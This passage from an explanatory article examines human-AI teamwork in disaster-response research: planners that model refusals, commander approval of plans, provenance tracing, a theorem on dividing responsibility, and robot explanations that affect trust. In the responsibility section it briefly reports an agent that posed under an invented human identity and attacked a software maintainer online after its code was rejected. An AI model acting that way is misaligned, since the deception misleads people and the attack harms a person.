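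Soon afterwards, the agent told AW to go back to HB. KD suggested that they "just decline and carry on", and both refused. When another instruction arrived for AW, KD asked, "Do they know we are already on the task?" AW eventually left to join someone else, and KD, who now had no task, went after him. Another team grew so tired of interruptions that it agreed to ignore the agent altogether.

KD was right to ask. They should probably have switched if the agent had taken their current task into account and found a better one, but they should have carried on if it had lost track of them. A short reason with the instruction, such as "leave 44, the cloud will reach it first", would have let them tell which had happened, provided it was the agent's real reason.

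Players also misunderstood what refusing did. It made the agent re-plan for everyone and kept the player from getting that target again for about a minute, but some players expected it to restore the previous plan, and others expected a new partner for the same target. A pair that refused to finish its own task could therefore interrupt people on the other side of the campus, who saw only another unexplained change. Refusals caused 6 of the 25 re-plans that Jiang and colleagues counted.

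Jiang and colleagues recommend that the agent explain its actions and show players how a refusal will make things worse for others. Both recommendations seem sensible, but the researchers did not test either one.

### Planning for refusals

Ramchurn and colleagues thought the agent could either support its instructions to join a distant partner, for example with an explanation, or give fewer of them. HAC-ER's builders chose to give fewer. In *Agile Planning for Real-World Disaster Response*, Wu, Ramchurn and colleagues (2015) gave the planner a model of when people refuse.

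Suppose plan P splits up an established pair and is worth 10 points if everyone accepts it, which has a 0.4 chance of happening. Plan Q keeps the pair together and is worth 8 points if everyone accepts it, which has a 0.9 chance. If anyone refuses either plan, the team loses time and can expect only 3 points from what is left.

- P is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.8 on average.
- Q is worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 3 = 7.5 on average.

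A planner that assumes people will obey proposes P, while one that allows for refusals proposes Q.

An explanation could change this choice. P becomes the better proposal once the chance of acceptance passes about 64%, so it might help to show the pair why splitting up would save time. But this holds only if P really is worth 10. If the planner doesn't know that one of them has twisted an ankle, the explanation could lead a player to accept a task they were right to refuse.

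Wu and colleagues' model adds to the state a count of how often each player has refused during the current step. Each player may refuse at most *k* times per step, and *k* was 3 in their simulations. For every plan, the model has a probability for each possible combination of players refusing it. With three players there are eight combinations, from nobody to all three. If everyone accepts, they act and the counts return to zero. If someone refuses, the situation stays the same, that person's count goes up by one, the team loses some points, and the agent proposes something else. Once all players have used up their refusals, the model assumes that they will carry out the plan. This ensures that the calculation reaches a decision, though a real firefighter could refuse a fourth time.

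The value of a proposal, leaving aside immediate rewards and costs, is then

(chance that all accept × value of what follows) + Σ (chance that group N refuses × value of the best next proposal)

where the sum covers every group N that might refuse. The 3 points in the example stand for that last value, which the planner has to work out. It can make a large difference. Suppose the agent could fall back on Q after a refusal of P, at a cost of 1 point. A refusal of P would then leave 7.5 − 1 = 6.5, and P would be worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6.5 = 7.9. It would now make sense to ask for P first, since starting with Q and falling back on P on the same terms gives only about 7.7.

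Planning for refusals makes the number of states thousands of times larger. A simple search would spend much of its time on long chains of refusals in which nobody rescues anything. Wu and colleagues avoid this by planning in two passes. In the first pass, the planner assumes that nobody will refuse and builds a tree of possible futures, with a value for each. In the second, it works backward through the tree, adds the refusals that might happen at each step, finds the best reply to each, and corrects the value of the original proposal. When a player refuses, the next proposal is often ready. The earlier planner had to start again, and its new plan could easily be refused too.

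In simulations with a maximum score of 170, two-pass planning beat the earlier approach by at least 28 points and took less time. The simulated responders had random preferences, so the simulations tested the method of calculation but not the assumptions about people. For games with real players, Wu and colleagues trained the model on refusals in previous trials and updated it during play.

Wu and colleagues then ran one pilot game with each planner, using different players. Players refused tasks eight times with the earlier planner and never with two-pass planning. The two-pass team also completed 80% of its tasks in 17 minutes, compared with 75% in 19 minutes for the other team, and none of its players lost health. The researchers do not present two games as conclusive, but the drop in refusals is consistent with what the method should do.

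This doesn't mean that players trusted the agent more, because the agent may only have stopped asking them to do things they disliked. Players who receive Q also never learn that P existed. If the agent wrongly predicts that they would refuse P, they lose a better plan and nobody notices. A faithful explanation of Q would have to mention the predicted refusal. A commander told only that Q had shorter walks would not think to ask the pair whether they would mind splitting up.

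### Putting headquarters in the loop

HAC-ER's builders also changed who controlled the plan. In the later games, the agent's instructions reached the players only after a person at headquarters had approved them. A commander asked the agent for a plan when she wanted one, and could drag players to different targets or tick a box marked "keep" to protect a task from the next re-plan.

In their account of HAC-ER, Ramchurn and colleagues compare two games of each kind. Forty people took part, with two at headquarters and eight in the field in each of the four games. Most were students, and researchers from the University of Nottingham staffed headquarters. Fischer, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2017), in *In-the-loop or on-the-loop?*, analysed the same games and added figures for the targets.

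| Total over two games | Agent instructs players directly | Headquarters approves plans |
|---|---|---|
| Assignments sent to players | 51 | 39 |
| Accepted | 24 (47%) | 30 (77%) |
| Refused | 11 | 1 |
| No full response | 16 | 8 |
| Completed | 21 (41%) | 28 (72%) |
| Targets rescued | 72% | 70% |

One sentence in the account of HAC-ER gives 21 as the number of tasks accepted when the agent instructed players directly, but the table beside it gives 24. The 21 is the number of tasks completed, including six that players did without both pressing "accept".

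Ramchurn and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to accept and complete tasks when a person at headquarters has confirmed or changed them. The differences in acceptance and completion are statistically significant, but approval by headquarters was only one of several changes.

The planner also differed between the two sets of games. Those with direct instructions used the earlier planner, and those with approval used two-pass planning. In Wu and colleagues' pilot, changing the planner eliminated refusals even though the agent still instructed players directly. The new planner alone could therefore explain the fall from 11 refusals to 1.

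The phones also now showed players their task on the map, which seems to have cleared up much of the confusion about where to go and with whom. After pressing "reject", players first saw a reminder of the deadline and a message asking if they were sure. The designers added these to discourage refusals. A refusal was also now only a request to headquarters, which made the final decision. A player might therefore accept a task without having a higher opinion of the plan.

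The way of counting also makes the later games look better. The agent proposed 45 assignments in those games, and headquarters approved 34 without changes and added 5 of its own. The other 11 proposals never reached the players, so they could not count as failures, whereas the 51 direct instructions include about 20 that the agent itself withdrew when it re-planned. If the 11 are counted, players accepted 30 of 50 assignments (60%) and completed 28 (56%). Those figures are still higher than the 47% and 41% for direct instructions, but with so few assignments the gaps could easily be due to chance. This count also treats every proposal that headquarters stopped as a failure, even though stopping bad instructions is part of its job, so a fair figure probably lies between the two counts.

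Acceptance is a poor measure of reliance. Jiang and colleagues found that players followed 30 of the 51 direct instructions but accepted only 24 on their phones. The significance tests also treat every assignment as independent, although all the assignments came from just two teams in each condition, and one pair that tended to refuse could account for several refusals.

The purpose of the game was to rescue targets, and the share that teams rescued hardly changed. The average number rescued rose from 11.5 to 14, but each game with direct instructions had 16 targets and each game with approval had 20. (The account of HAC-ER gives 20 targets for all four games, but only 16 fits the percentage that Fischer and colleagues report.) Having more targets on the same campus may have made it easier to find one nearby. The later system wasted fewer instructions, which matters to tired people on foot,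 but we can't tell from these games how much of that was due to headquarters. Testing this would have required keeping the planner and the phones the same and changing only whether a person approved the plan.

### When headquarters overruled the agent

Fischer and colleagues also filmed the people at headquarters, and the recordings show more than the percentages do about how they judged the plans. In one game, two commanders watched a pair carry a target to the safe zone and agreed that the pair should go to number 36 next. When the agent proposed the same thing a minute and a half later, one of them said "36, yes" and confirmed it. This approval reflected their own judgement, because they had decided before they saw the agent's advice.

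Other approvals probably meant less, because commanders sometimes confirmed a plan quickly and without discussion. As a result, the agent broke up teams for no good reason. Fischer and colleagues call this complacency but do not report how often it happened.

On another occasion, a commander caught this kind of mistake. The agent's plan gave new work to two players who were already walking to a target. "What? Why am I getting?" he began, and then saw on his screen that one of the two had not accepted the task, so the agent had counted them as free. He ticked "keep", asked for another plan and approved it, all within about 20 seconds and without the players knowing. The screen showed him the false assumption behind the plan, though it didn't explain the plan in words, and he already knew from the map what the players were doing.

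In another game, the commander called the agent's opening plan "stupid" and replaced three of its four targets with the ones closest to the radiation. He told his colleague that they should get the far ones first. Headquarters later had to cancel two assignments, two players died trying to reach a target in the cloud, and only one of the three changed assignments succeeded.

Overruling the agent could also be right. During the earlier games, Ramchurn and colleagues report, someone at headquarters sent players to a target that the agent had calculated they could not reach before the cloud. The agent had underestimated how fast the players could run, and they rescued the target.

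Both commanders took a risk with the cloud that the agent's plan avoided. To judge the plan, they would have needed the estimates behind it, such as when the cloud would reach the target and how long the agent expected the players to take, rather than a general assurance that it was safe. Someone who had watched the players sprint could have corrected the agent's estimate of their time. The commander who wanted the far targets first might have noticed that his players would arrive too late.

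Fischer and colleagues suggest that the agent could simulate a commander's changes and point out likely problems before the commander confirms them. This would be similar to comparing completion times on HAC-ER's drone screen, but harder because people may refuse the new plan as well. They rightly worry about giving commanders too much to read. The commander who changed the opening plan took 35 seconds to do so, while all eight players waited in the safe zone and the cloud kept spreading.

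## Tracing a decision back through people and agents

A commander who approves a rescue plan in HAC-ER may be relying on a stranger's text message, a volunteer's interpretation of it, a statistical model and a drone operator's interpretation of a video. She can't check all of these, and a team may already be on its way when one turns out to be wrong. HAC-ER's software therefore estimates how reliable each kind of report is and records which decisions depend on which information.

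### Weighing reports from the public

In CrowdScanner, the part of HAC-ER that maps likely emergencies, volunteers label each public report as a particular kind of emergency, as a sign that nothing is wrong, or as irrelevant. They can also correct the report's location. A statistical model then estimates how informative each label is about whether there is an emergency.

For each source and label, the model estimates how often the label appears in places with an emergency and in places without one. Suppose, as an invented example, that 30% of places have an emergency. The label "medical help needed" appears in 60% of those places and 10% of the others, and "collapsed building" appears in 40% and 20%, respectively.

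- The medical label raises the chance of an emergency from 30% to 72%, because (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.72.
- The collapsed-building label raises it only to 46%.
- Both labels together raise it to 84%.

The last figure assumes the two reports are independent. If one person was only repeating the other, the model has counted the same evidence twice. This is a real risk in a disaster. Ramchurn and colleagues point out that people retweet old messages and that several news channels may share one source.

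The model works without data on which reports are true. It starts with rough assumptions, estimates where the emergencies are, uses that estimate to reassess each label, and repeats the process. Labels that fit the rest of the evidence gain weight. This works well if sources make different mistakes, but a rumour that many people believe could look like reliable evidence.

HAC-ER's builders tried the model on reports that people in Haiti sent to Ushahidi, a crisis-mapping platform, after the 2010 earthquake. The reports were anonymous, so the model could rate kinds of report but not individual people. The builders added simulated reports from first responders and gave these a higher initial trust level.

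Most places had no reports. The model fills these gaps by treating risk as changing gradually across the map, so a report raises the estimate nearby and has less effect further away. The Ushahidi data recorded emergencies but never their absence, so the builders couldn't use it to set how quickly this effect fades. They used a satellite survey of damaged buildings instead, assuming that emergencies cluster in much the same way.

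The commander also gets a map of the model's uncertainty, which helps her decide where to send a drone. In the Haiti simulation, uncertainty fell where the responders agreed with the public and rose where they disagreed.

To test the gap-filling, Ramchurn and colleagues compared the full model with a simpler version that does not fill gaps. They gave the simpler version all 2,723 reports, which covered 675 places, and used its output as the reference. The full model came within 0.1 of this reference, on a scale from 0 to 1, with only 439 of the 675 labels (65%). That could save volunteers a lot of reading in the first hours of a disaster. But the reference was itself a model's output, and nobody compared either map with what had happened on the ground. If false reports had made the reference wrong, the full model would have scored well by making the same mistakes.

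### Following a mistake to the people it affects

A map of probabilities doesn't show a commander which reports led to a particular plan. For this, HAC-ER keeps a provenance record in a standard format from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the body that sets technical standards for the web. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) describes the history of anything from a file to a painting with three basic concepts:

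- An **entity** is a thing, such as a report, a target or a plan.
- An **activity** happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. Checking a target on a drone's video is an activity.
- An **agent** bears some responsibility for an entity or an activity. W3C uses the word for people and organisations as well as software, so "responsible party" is a clearer name here.

One kind of link attributes an entity to the party responsible for it, and another shows that one party acted on behalf of another. For example, if a student publishes a web page because her department told her to, the department keeps some of the responsibility. The most important link for HAC-ER is derivation, which shows that one entity came from another.

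W3C leaves system builders to decide what counts as a derivation. For example, a painter who mixes a colour but never puts it on the canvas has used the paint while making the picture, but the picture doesn't derive from it. So software that logs everything a planner reads will connect a plan to many things that had no influence on it.

Ramchurn and colleagues follow one mistake through the record. CrowdScanner proposed a target from several public reports. A drone operator at headquarters checked it and marked it as damaged infrastructure. The planner turned it into a task for a medic and a transporter, and a commander and both responders confirmed the plan, number 166 in the record. A second check showed that the target was a water source, but judging by the times in the record, this came about five minutes after the first check, long enough for the pair to have set off.

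HAC-ER has a separate piece of software, the provenance agent, for this situation. It works in three steps:

1. It receives a notice that someone has withdrawn a piece of information, in this case the first version of the target.
2. It follows the derivation links forward to everything that came from that information. Here it finds the task, the instructions and plan 166.
3. It picks out the decisions that people have already confirmed and warns whoever confirmed them. The warning lists what the mistake may have affected and includes the history of each item.

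In tests, commanders received these warnings less than a minute after the change. Ramchurn and colleagues don't report how many tests they ran or what the commanders did next. A fast warning helps only if the commander reads it and can reach the team. Experts who tried HAC-ER worried about how much it relied on mobile phone coverage.

The provenance agent also relies on someone else to find and correct mistakes, and on every other part of the system to record its links properly. If a link were missing, the commander wouldn't be told about a correction that affected her plan. Too many links would give her warnings about changes that made no difference to it, and she might start to ignore the warnings.

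### What the record leaves unexplained

The record can show the commander that plan 166 relied on a drone operator's mistaken judgement, but not why the planner chose this medic and this transporter, or why it sent them to this target before another. Those choices depended on how the planner scored the alternatives, and the record holds only the resulting plan. So she can't tell from the warning whether to cancel. A water source might still be worth the trip, but to find out she would have to have the planner make a new plan with the corrected target.

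A provenance record faithfully explains where a decision came from, provided that each component reports its inputs accurately. It is less clear whether the record improves people's judgement. Ramchurn and colleagues write that responders had significantly more confidence in crowd reports when they could trace them, but give no figures. More confidence would be useful when a report comes from a known aid worker, but a responder who traces a rumour to its source should end up with less. Experts who tried the system were warier of information that outsiders could easily manipulate, and were unsure how to set the starting level of trust in each source.

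Even for responsibility, the record may not identify a person. HAC-ER attributed the wrong label to "uav_silver_commander", which is a role, so an investigator would need a staff rota to learn who held it that day. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) argues that a detailed record assigns no legal responsibility unless it leads to someone identifiable. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which nobody could identify the person who ran an agent. The agent ran on OpenClaw, an open-source system, and used an invented human identity. It attacked a software project's maintainer online after the project rejected its code.

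A record also doesn't measure how much each party contributed. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose comparing the chance of the harm with and without each party's decisions. If the chance of a wasted trip was 60% with the operator's label and 10% without it, the label contributed 50 percentage points. This comparison requires a causal model as well as a record, because nobody observes what would have happened without the label.

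### A theorem about dividing responsibility

The people who sent the reports, the drone operator, the planner and the commander all had a part in plan 166. Tibebu and Shemtaga, in *The Accountability Horizon* (April 2026), argue that there is no acceptable way to divide responsibility for what some teams do.

They define a human-agent collective as a set of people, a set of AI agents, a shared environment, a graph showing whose output influences whom, and a causal model of how everyone's actions lead to outcomes. This definition is narrower than Jennings and colleagues' idea, because the members and the links between them stay fixed during the analysis.

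They then give each AI agent four autonomy scores between 0 and 1:

- **Epistemic autonomy:** how independent its beliefs are of its supervisor's.
- **Executive autonomy:** how often it acts outside what the supervisor would approve.
- **Evaluative autonomy:** how far its goals differ from the supervisor's.
- **Social autonomy:** how much of its communication with others it starts itself.

A weighted average of the four gives the agent's overall autonomy, A. The Collective Autonomy Index combines these averages and gives more weight to agents that influence many others:

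Λ = (1/k) Σ A(m) × d(m)/d_max

Here *k* is the number of AI agents, d(m) is the number of outgoing links from agent *m* (its out-degree), and d_max is the highest out-degree in the graph. If two agents have autonomy 0.8 and 0.4 and out-degrees 3 and 1, and 3 is the highest in the graph, the index is (0.8 × 3/3 + 0.4 × 1/3) / 2, or about 0.47.

The theorem itself concerns shares of responsibility, and Tibebu and Shemtaga require these shares to meet four conditions:

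- **Attributability:** only members whose actions affected the outcome can have a share.
- **Foreseeability:** a member's share can't exceed the probability that the member could have given to the outcome, knowing what they knew when they acted.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one member has a share above some minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

Decisions are hard to trace back through feedback loops that contain both people and AI agents. Suppose a commander changes a plan, a planner responds with a new one, a mapping agent updates its map to match, and the commander reacts to the map. The final result depends on how all three adjust to each other. Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply each AI agent's epistemic and executive autonomy and take the lowest product. If the lowest product is 0.7, they argue, no member of the loop can foresee more than 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 of the result. Together,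 three members can then take at most 0.9 of the responsibility. In Tibebu and Shemtaga's account, nobody outside the loop can take the other 0.1, because outsiders had no effect on the result.

In general, a loop of *n* members falls short when the lowest product is above 1 − 1/n, a threshold called the Accountability Horizon. The threshold is 0.5 for a loop of two and about 0.67 for a loop of three. If people review the AI agents' work and nothing feeds back to the agents, the theorem doesn't apply because there is no such loop.

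The index of 0.47 is not used in this test, and comparing it with the threshold would be a mistake. One of Tibebu and Shemtaga's own examples, an imaginary trading firm, passes because its lowest product, 0.621, is below the threshold of 0.667, even though its index, 0.694, is above it.

Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that audits and records can't solve the problem unless they also reduce the agents' autonomy. An explanation might do that. If a planner shows the commander its estimates before she decides, its beliefs are less independent of hers and its epistemic autonomy falls. A record that investigators read afterwards would not reduce it. Tibebu and Shemtaga also ran the calculation on 3,000 randomly generated collectives, but they say this tests only the model's consistency, not whether it describes real teams.

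### How well the assumptions fit a real team

HAC-ER's planner and a commander form a loop of two, with a threshold of 0.5. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest estimating executive autonomy from past approvals and rejections. In the later AtomicOrchid games, headquarters approved 34 of the planner's 45 proposals unchanged, which would put headquarters' executive autonomy at about 0.24. Even if its epistemic autonomy were 1, the maximum, the product of the two would be far below the threshold.

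However, every careless approval makes the planner look less autonomous, so a team that relied on it blindly would get the safest score.

The rule about outsiders doesn't fit HAC-ER. An outsider's actions can change the information that the loop's members apply their rules to, even though, as Tibebu and Shemtaga reason, the rules stay the same. The drone operator who mislabelled the target was outside the loop between planner and commander, and plan 166 would not have existed without that label. Whoever set the planner's estimate of how fast people run, which proved too low in an earlier game, was also outside the loop and influenced its information. If outsiders can have a share of the responsibility, the loop's members don't have to account for all of it.

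Leaving out the designers can also obscure people's responsibility for a failure. In a 2026 AI Matters article, also published by AIhub, Larry Medsker and Sumit Virmani warn that blaming a failure on a system's "autonomous nature" draws attention away from the people who trained it, set its permissions and deployed it.

The foreseeability condition is harder to defend. If an operator flies a drone by hand in a high wind, knowing there is a one in ten chance that it will hit someone, and it does, most people would hold her fully responsible because she knew the risk. Under this condition her share can't exceed 0.1, and there is nobody else to take the rest. The four conditions therefore conflict even in an unlikely accident that involves no AI agent and no loop, although Tibebu and Shemtaga maintain that an acceptable division always exists in such cases.

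Likely outcomes cause the opposite problem. A planner could form its beliefs without any input from the commander and still send teams to the nearest target 95 times out of 100. Anyone who had watched it for a day could foresee this choice, but if the planner's epistemic and executive autonomy were both 1, the theorem would put everyone's foresight at zero. A formula in the paper's appendix accounts for how common an outcome is, but the limit used in the theorem leaves this out. As it stands, the threshold doesn't reliably separate teams that can divide responsibility from those that can't.

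The proof also holds only if every loop settles into a stable result. LT, the AtomicOrchid player whose target kept changing, was in a loop that hadn't settled when she needed to act.

In a preprint responding to the theorem, Robert Blanchette accepts it, reports that he reached the same result independently, and applies it to court cases about criminal risk scores, discrimination by algorithms and medical decisions. He argues that systems should not have authority over a decision when nobody can establish who or what caused it. His cases show that courts struggle to trace decisions, but they could struggle even if the theorem were wrong.

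Hu and colleagues also make the shares of responsibility add up to 1, but they give any remainder to institutions that could have prevented the gap, for example through certification or monitoring, and failed to. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) rejects shares altogether, arguing that responsibility is "not a pie". If an agent causes harm, the person who instructed it and the company that built it may each owe a full account of what they did, even if neither could have foreseen the harm. Owing an account does not mean deserving blame, since a good answer may show that the person did nothing wrong.

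*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* leaves teams with several agents for later work, but the law already has a similar rule for groups. Under joint and several liability, a court can hold each defendant liable for the whole harm. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite this rule in support of their completeness condition, although the shares of three fully liable defendants add up to 3.

For plan 166, the drone operator would have to explain why a water source looked like damage, and the commander would have to explain what she checked before confirming the plan. The provenance record would help both answer. The medic and the transporter could ask for these explanations without anyone first working out percentages.

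## A scouting robot that explains its own calculations

HAC-ER's records could show which report a plan relied on, but not how the planner had weighed it. An agent's software can explain that too by turning parts of the calculation into sentences. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) did this in *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* for a simulated robot that scouts buildings for a human teammate. Researchers had already generated explanations from rule-based expert systems and from Markov decision processes, the kind of model behind the AtomicOrchid planner, but Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier work that did so for an agent that can't see the whole situation.

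The person and the robot search a town one building at a time. The robot goes in first with a sensor for chemical and other weapons, a camera for spotting gunmen, and a microphone that picks up conversations. It declares the building safe or dangerous, and the person decides whether to put on protective gear before following. The gear takes about 30 seconds to put on and about as long to take off. A person who meets a danger without it dies in the game, and the team has to search the whole town again.

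### How the robot decides

The robot uses a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which extends the model behind AtomicOrchid's planner. Because the robot can't see directly whether a building is dangerous, its model also needs a list of possible sensor readings and the probability of each reading in each state. The robot keeps a belief, which is a probability for every state, and updates it after each reading:

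new belief in s′ ∝ O(o | s′) Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

Here b(s) is the old belief in state *s*, P(s′ | s, a) is the transition probability, as in AtomicOrchid's planner, and O(o | s′) is the chance of reading *o* if the true state is *s′*. The ∝ sign means the robot then scales the results to add up to 1. Scanning a building doesn't change what is inside, so for a single building the robot only has to multiply its old belief by the chance of the reading.

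In an invented example, 20% of buildings are dangerous. The robot's only sensor detects 90% of dangers and gives a false alarm in 10% of safe buildings.

- **Clear reading:** the chance of danger and a clear reading is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and the chance of safety and a clear reading is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The chance of danger is now 0.02 / 0.74, or about 0.03.
- **Alarm:** the two figures are 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The chance of danger is now 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69.

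To turn a belief into advice, the robot needs penalties for the possible outcomes. Suppose wearing the gear carries a penalty of 5 points for the lost time, and meeting a danger without it carries a penalty of 100. If the chance of danger is *p*, the average penalty for going in without gear is 100*p*, so the gear is worth wearing whenever *p* is above 0.05. The robot therefore advises gear after an alarm, when the average penalty without it is 69, but not after a clear reading, when it is only 2.7.

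Without a scan, the person should wear the gear everywhere, at a penalty of 5 per building. With the robot's advice, the average penalty falls to 3.3, of which 1.3 comes from wearing gear after alarms and 2 from dangers the sensor misses. Even the best available policy includes those misses, so a robot that calculates perfectly will still sometimes send its teammate into danger.

### Three ways to give the same advice

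After a clear reading, the robot in the example could send any of these messages:

- **Advice alone:** "This building is safe. You can go in without gear."
- **Advice with confidence:** "This building is safe. I am 97% confident."
- **Advice with the reading and its error rate:** "This building is safe. My sensor found nothing. It misses 10% of dangers and gives a false alarm in 10% of safe buildings."

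The person can't tell from the first message whether the recommendation is solid or doubtful, while the second lets her take into account how bad each mistake would be. Suppose a second sensor, equally good and independent of the first, raises an alarm in the same building. The two readings cancel out, and the chance of danger goes back to 20%. A robot that calls a building safe whenever safety is more likely than danger would still call this one safe, with 80% confidence. The person should put the gear on anyway, because entering a dangerous building without it is so much worse than wearing it needlessly that she needs to be at least 95% sure the building is safe before going without.

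The third message lets her check the robot's assumptions. If she has seen the sensor miss most of the dangers so far, she has reason to doubt the 10% miss rate, and therefore the 97%. If the true miss rate were 60%, the chance of danger after a clear reading would be about 14%, enough to justify the gear. But she has to do the arithmetic herself, and the message doesn't include how common danger is. After an alarm, she might take the 90% detection rate to mean a 90% chance of danger, when the real figure is 69%.

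Wang and colleagues wrote sentence templates for each part of their robot's model. Software can fill in the templates from the same model that produced the advice, so all three messages can be faithful to the robot's calculations.

| Part of the model | What the robot can tell its teammate |
|---|---|
| Action | Whether it thinks the building is safe |
| Belief about the state | How confident it is |
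| Transition probabilities | The chance of injury without gear |
| Observation | What each sensor picked up |
| Observation probabilities | How often a sensor fails, such as a camera that misses 30% of gunmen |
| Rewards | That going in unprotected is dangerous, or that the gear will slow the person down |

### The 2016 experiments

Wang and colleagues recruited 220 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and analysed the results of 202. Each person played three missions of eight buildings with one version of the robot. Some robots were always right, while others had a faulty camera that failed to detect gunmen, so they sometimes called a dangerous building safe but never called a safe building dangerous.

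Another 2016 paper, *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill), covers 140 people and reports that the faulty robot was wrong 16.7% of the time. Its averages match those of the larger study almost exactly, so the two papers seem to describe mostly the same participants, and this one doesn't independently confirm the larger study.

The researchers tested the robot's advice alone and with each of three explanations. The first gave the readings from the weapons sensor and the camera, the second also included the microphone reading, and the third gave the robot's confidence. None gave the sensors' error rates. The results with the faulty robot were as follows.

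| | Advice alone | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 4.28 | 6.07 | 6.15 |
| Feeling of understanding it (1 to 7) | 3.66 | 4.46 | 5.71 | 5.51 |
| Successful missions | 52.2% | 43.0% | 93.7% | 97.0% |
| Correct decisions about gear | 71.9% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 91.9% |
| Recommendations followed | 74.2% | 77.0% | 81.5% | 84.6% |
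| *Followed when right (estimate)* | 78% | 81% | 91% | 96% |
| *Followed when wrong (estimate)* | 57% | 59% | 34% | 28% |

The last two rows are not in the papers, but they follow from the other figures. A person decides correctly by following right advice or refusing wrong advice. For advice alone, adding the percentage of advice followed to the percentage of correct decisions (74.2 + 71.9) counts the right advice that people followed twice and all the wrong advice once. Subtracting the 16.7% of advice that was wrong and halving the result gives 64.7%. So out of every 100 recommendations, people followed about 65 of the 83 right ones and 9.5 of the 16.7 wrong ones. These are rough estimates, partly because people who died searched the same buildings again. A later paper gives the robot's error rate as 20%, which would change the estimates by only a few points.

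The three-sensor and confidence messages seem to have reduced both underreliance and overreliance. Always obeying the robot would have made people right 83.3% of the time. People who received either message did better than that, while people who received advice alone did worse.

The two-sensor message was longer than the confidence message but hardly helped, because a report that the camera had detected no gunmen was no use to anyone who suspected the camera was broken. The microphone provided a second source of evidence, since a suspicious conversation in a building where the camera detected nobody was a good reason to put the gear on. The confidence message gave a similar warning, because the robot's confidence fell when its sensor readings conflicted.

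With the robot that was always right, explanations made no significant difference to anything the researchers measured. People followed 93.4% of its recommendations when it gave no explanation and 87.8% when it stated its confidence. This difference may be due to chance, but a message such as "78% confident" could also give people a reason to reject correct advice.

Wang and colleagues tested the messages in two rounds, which weakens the comparison between explanations. They first tested advice alone and the two-sensor message, saw little difference, and then recruited new people to try the other two. Both messages from the first round did badly and both from the second did well, so another difference between the rounds may account for part of the gap. Also, all 18 people excluded for incomplete records had been getting explanations. If the least patient people gave up, those who remained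 may have been unusually careful readers.

### What people's trust ratings measured

People rated the faulty robot's ability at 6.15 out of 7 when it stated its confidence, and the perfect robot's at 6.18. These ratings were poorly calibrated, because the faulty robot was wrong about one time in six and the perfect robot was never wrong. People's decisions were better calibrated than their ratings, since they rejected most of the faulty robot's mistakes.

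*The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations*, by Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, suggests a reason, based on a mission-by-mission analysis of 105 people who had worked with the faulty robot, apparently in the same experiments. The people who trusted the robot most were those who ignored its wrong recommendation and then followed its next one, which was right. People who followed the wrong recommendation trusted the robot less, whatever they did next.

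By the third mission, trust correlated at 0.54 with how often people decided correctly, but only at 0.28 with how often they followed the robot (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Wang and colleagues conclude that trust may depend less on believing the robot is right than on understanding when it is right. In the terms used for human-agent collectives, people may have been rating how predictable the robot was. But the correlation would look much the same if people whose missions went well gave the robot some of the credit.

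People's feeling that they understood the robot is harder to justify. They couldn't tell from a confidence figure how the robot had reached its conclusion, yet those who received one felt that they understood its decisions much better. People also felt that they understood the perfect robot well when it explained nothing, rating their understanding at 5.82 on average. They may have mistaken the absence of unpleasant surprises for understanding.

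### A test of understanding

Wang, Pynadath and colleagues tested that feeling in a follow-up study, *Is It My Looks?* (2018), in which 61 students at a US military school each played eight missions of 15 buildings. The robot was wrong about three buildings in every mission. For each student, it stated its confidence along with its advice in half the missions and gave only advice in the others. After each mission, the students had to name the part of the robot that needed repair.

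| | Advice alone | With confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 2.99 | 5.07 |
| Feeling of understanding it (1 to 7) | 2.75 | 3.65 |
| Score for naming the faulty part (0 to 1) | 0.414 | 0.275 |
| Recommendations followed | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Correct decisions | 69% | 85.1% |

The rise in correct decisions is stronger evidence than the 2016 result because it can't come from a difference between two groups of people. Confidence messages made these students follow the robot less often, whereas the people in 2016 had followed it slightly more often. By the same estimate as before, students followed nearly all of the wrong recommendations when they got advice alone, and about a third when they got confidence messages.

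The rules may explain why students who got advice alone were so compliant. An injury now lost the team three minutes instead of forcing it to search the whole town again, and the team had only ten minutes. Putting on the gear and taking it off took 40 seconds, so doing this for all 15 buildings would have used up all of that time. Students therefore had more reason to accept the robot's advice that a building was safe. A good explanation can apparently raise or lower reliance, depending on how high it was to begin with.

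Wang and colleagues take it as a sign of good calibration that students followed 78.9% of recommendations from a robot that was right 80% of the time. The match is weak evidence by itself, because someone who followed 80% of the advice at random would be right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), about as often as the students who got only the advice. The 85.1% accuracy is better evidence, because students could reach it only by choosing correctly which recommendations to reject.

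Students felt they understood the robot better when it gave its confidence, but they were worse at working out what was wrong with it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the confidence figure spared them the effort of learning this from experience. That's reasonable for someone who only has to decide about gear, but not for someone who has to repair the robot or notice when the confidence figure has become unreliable. The three-sensor message might be better at helping people find the fault, but the follow-up didn't include it.

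After the first mission, students trusted a version of the robot that looked like a dog less than one that looked like a machine (3.58 against 4.39), but not after later missions. The robot's admissions of mistakes and promises to learn from them made no significant difference overall.

Confidence scores may also work less well in other tasks. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared many kinds of explanation in a study of 286 people and reported shortcomings in confidence scores. They found more benefit in counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have had to change for the agent to decide differently.

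### Who needs an explanation

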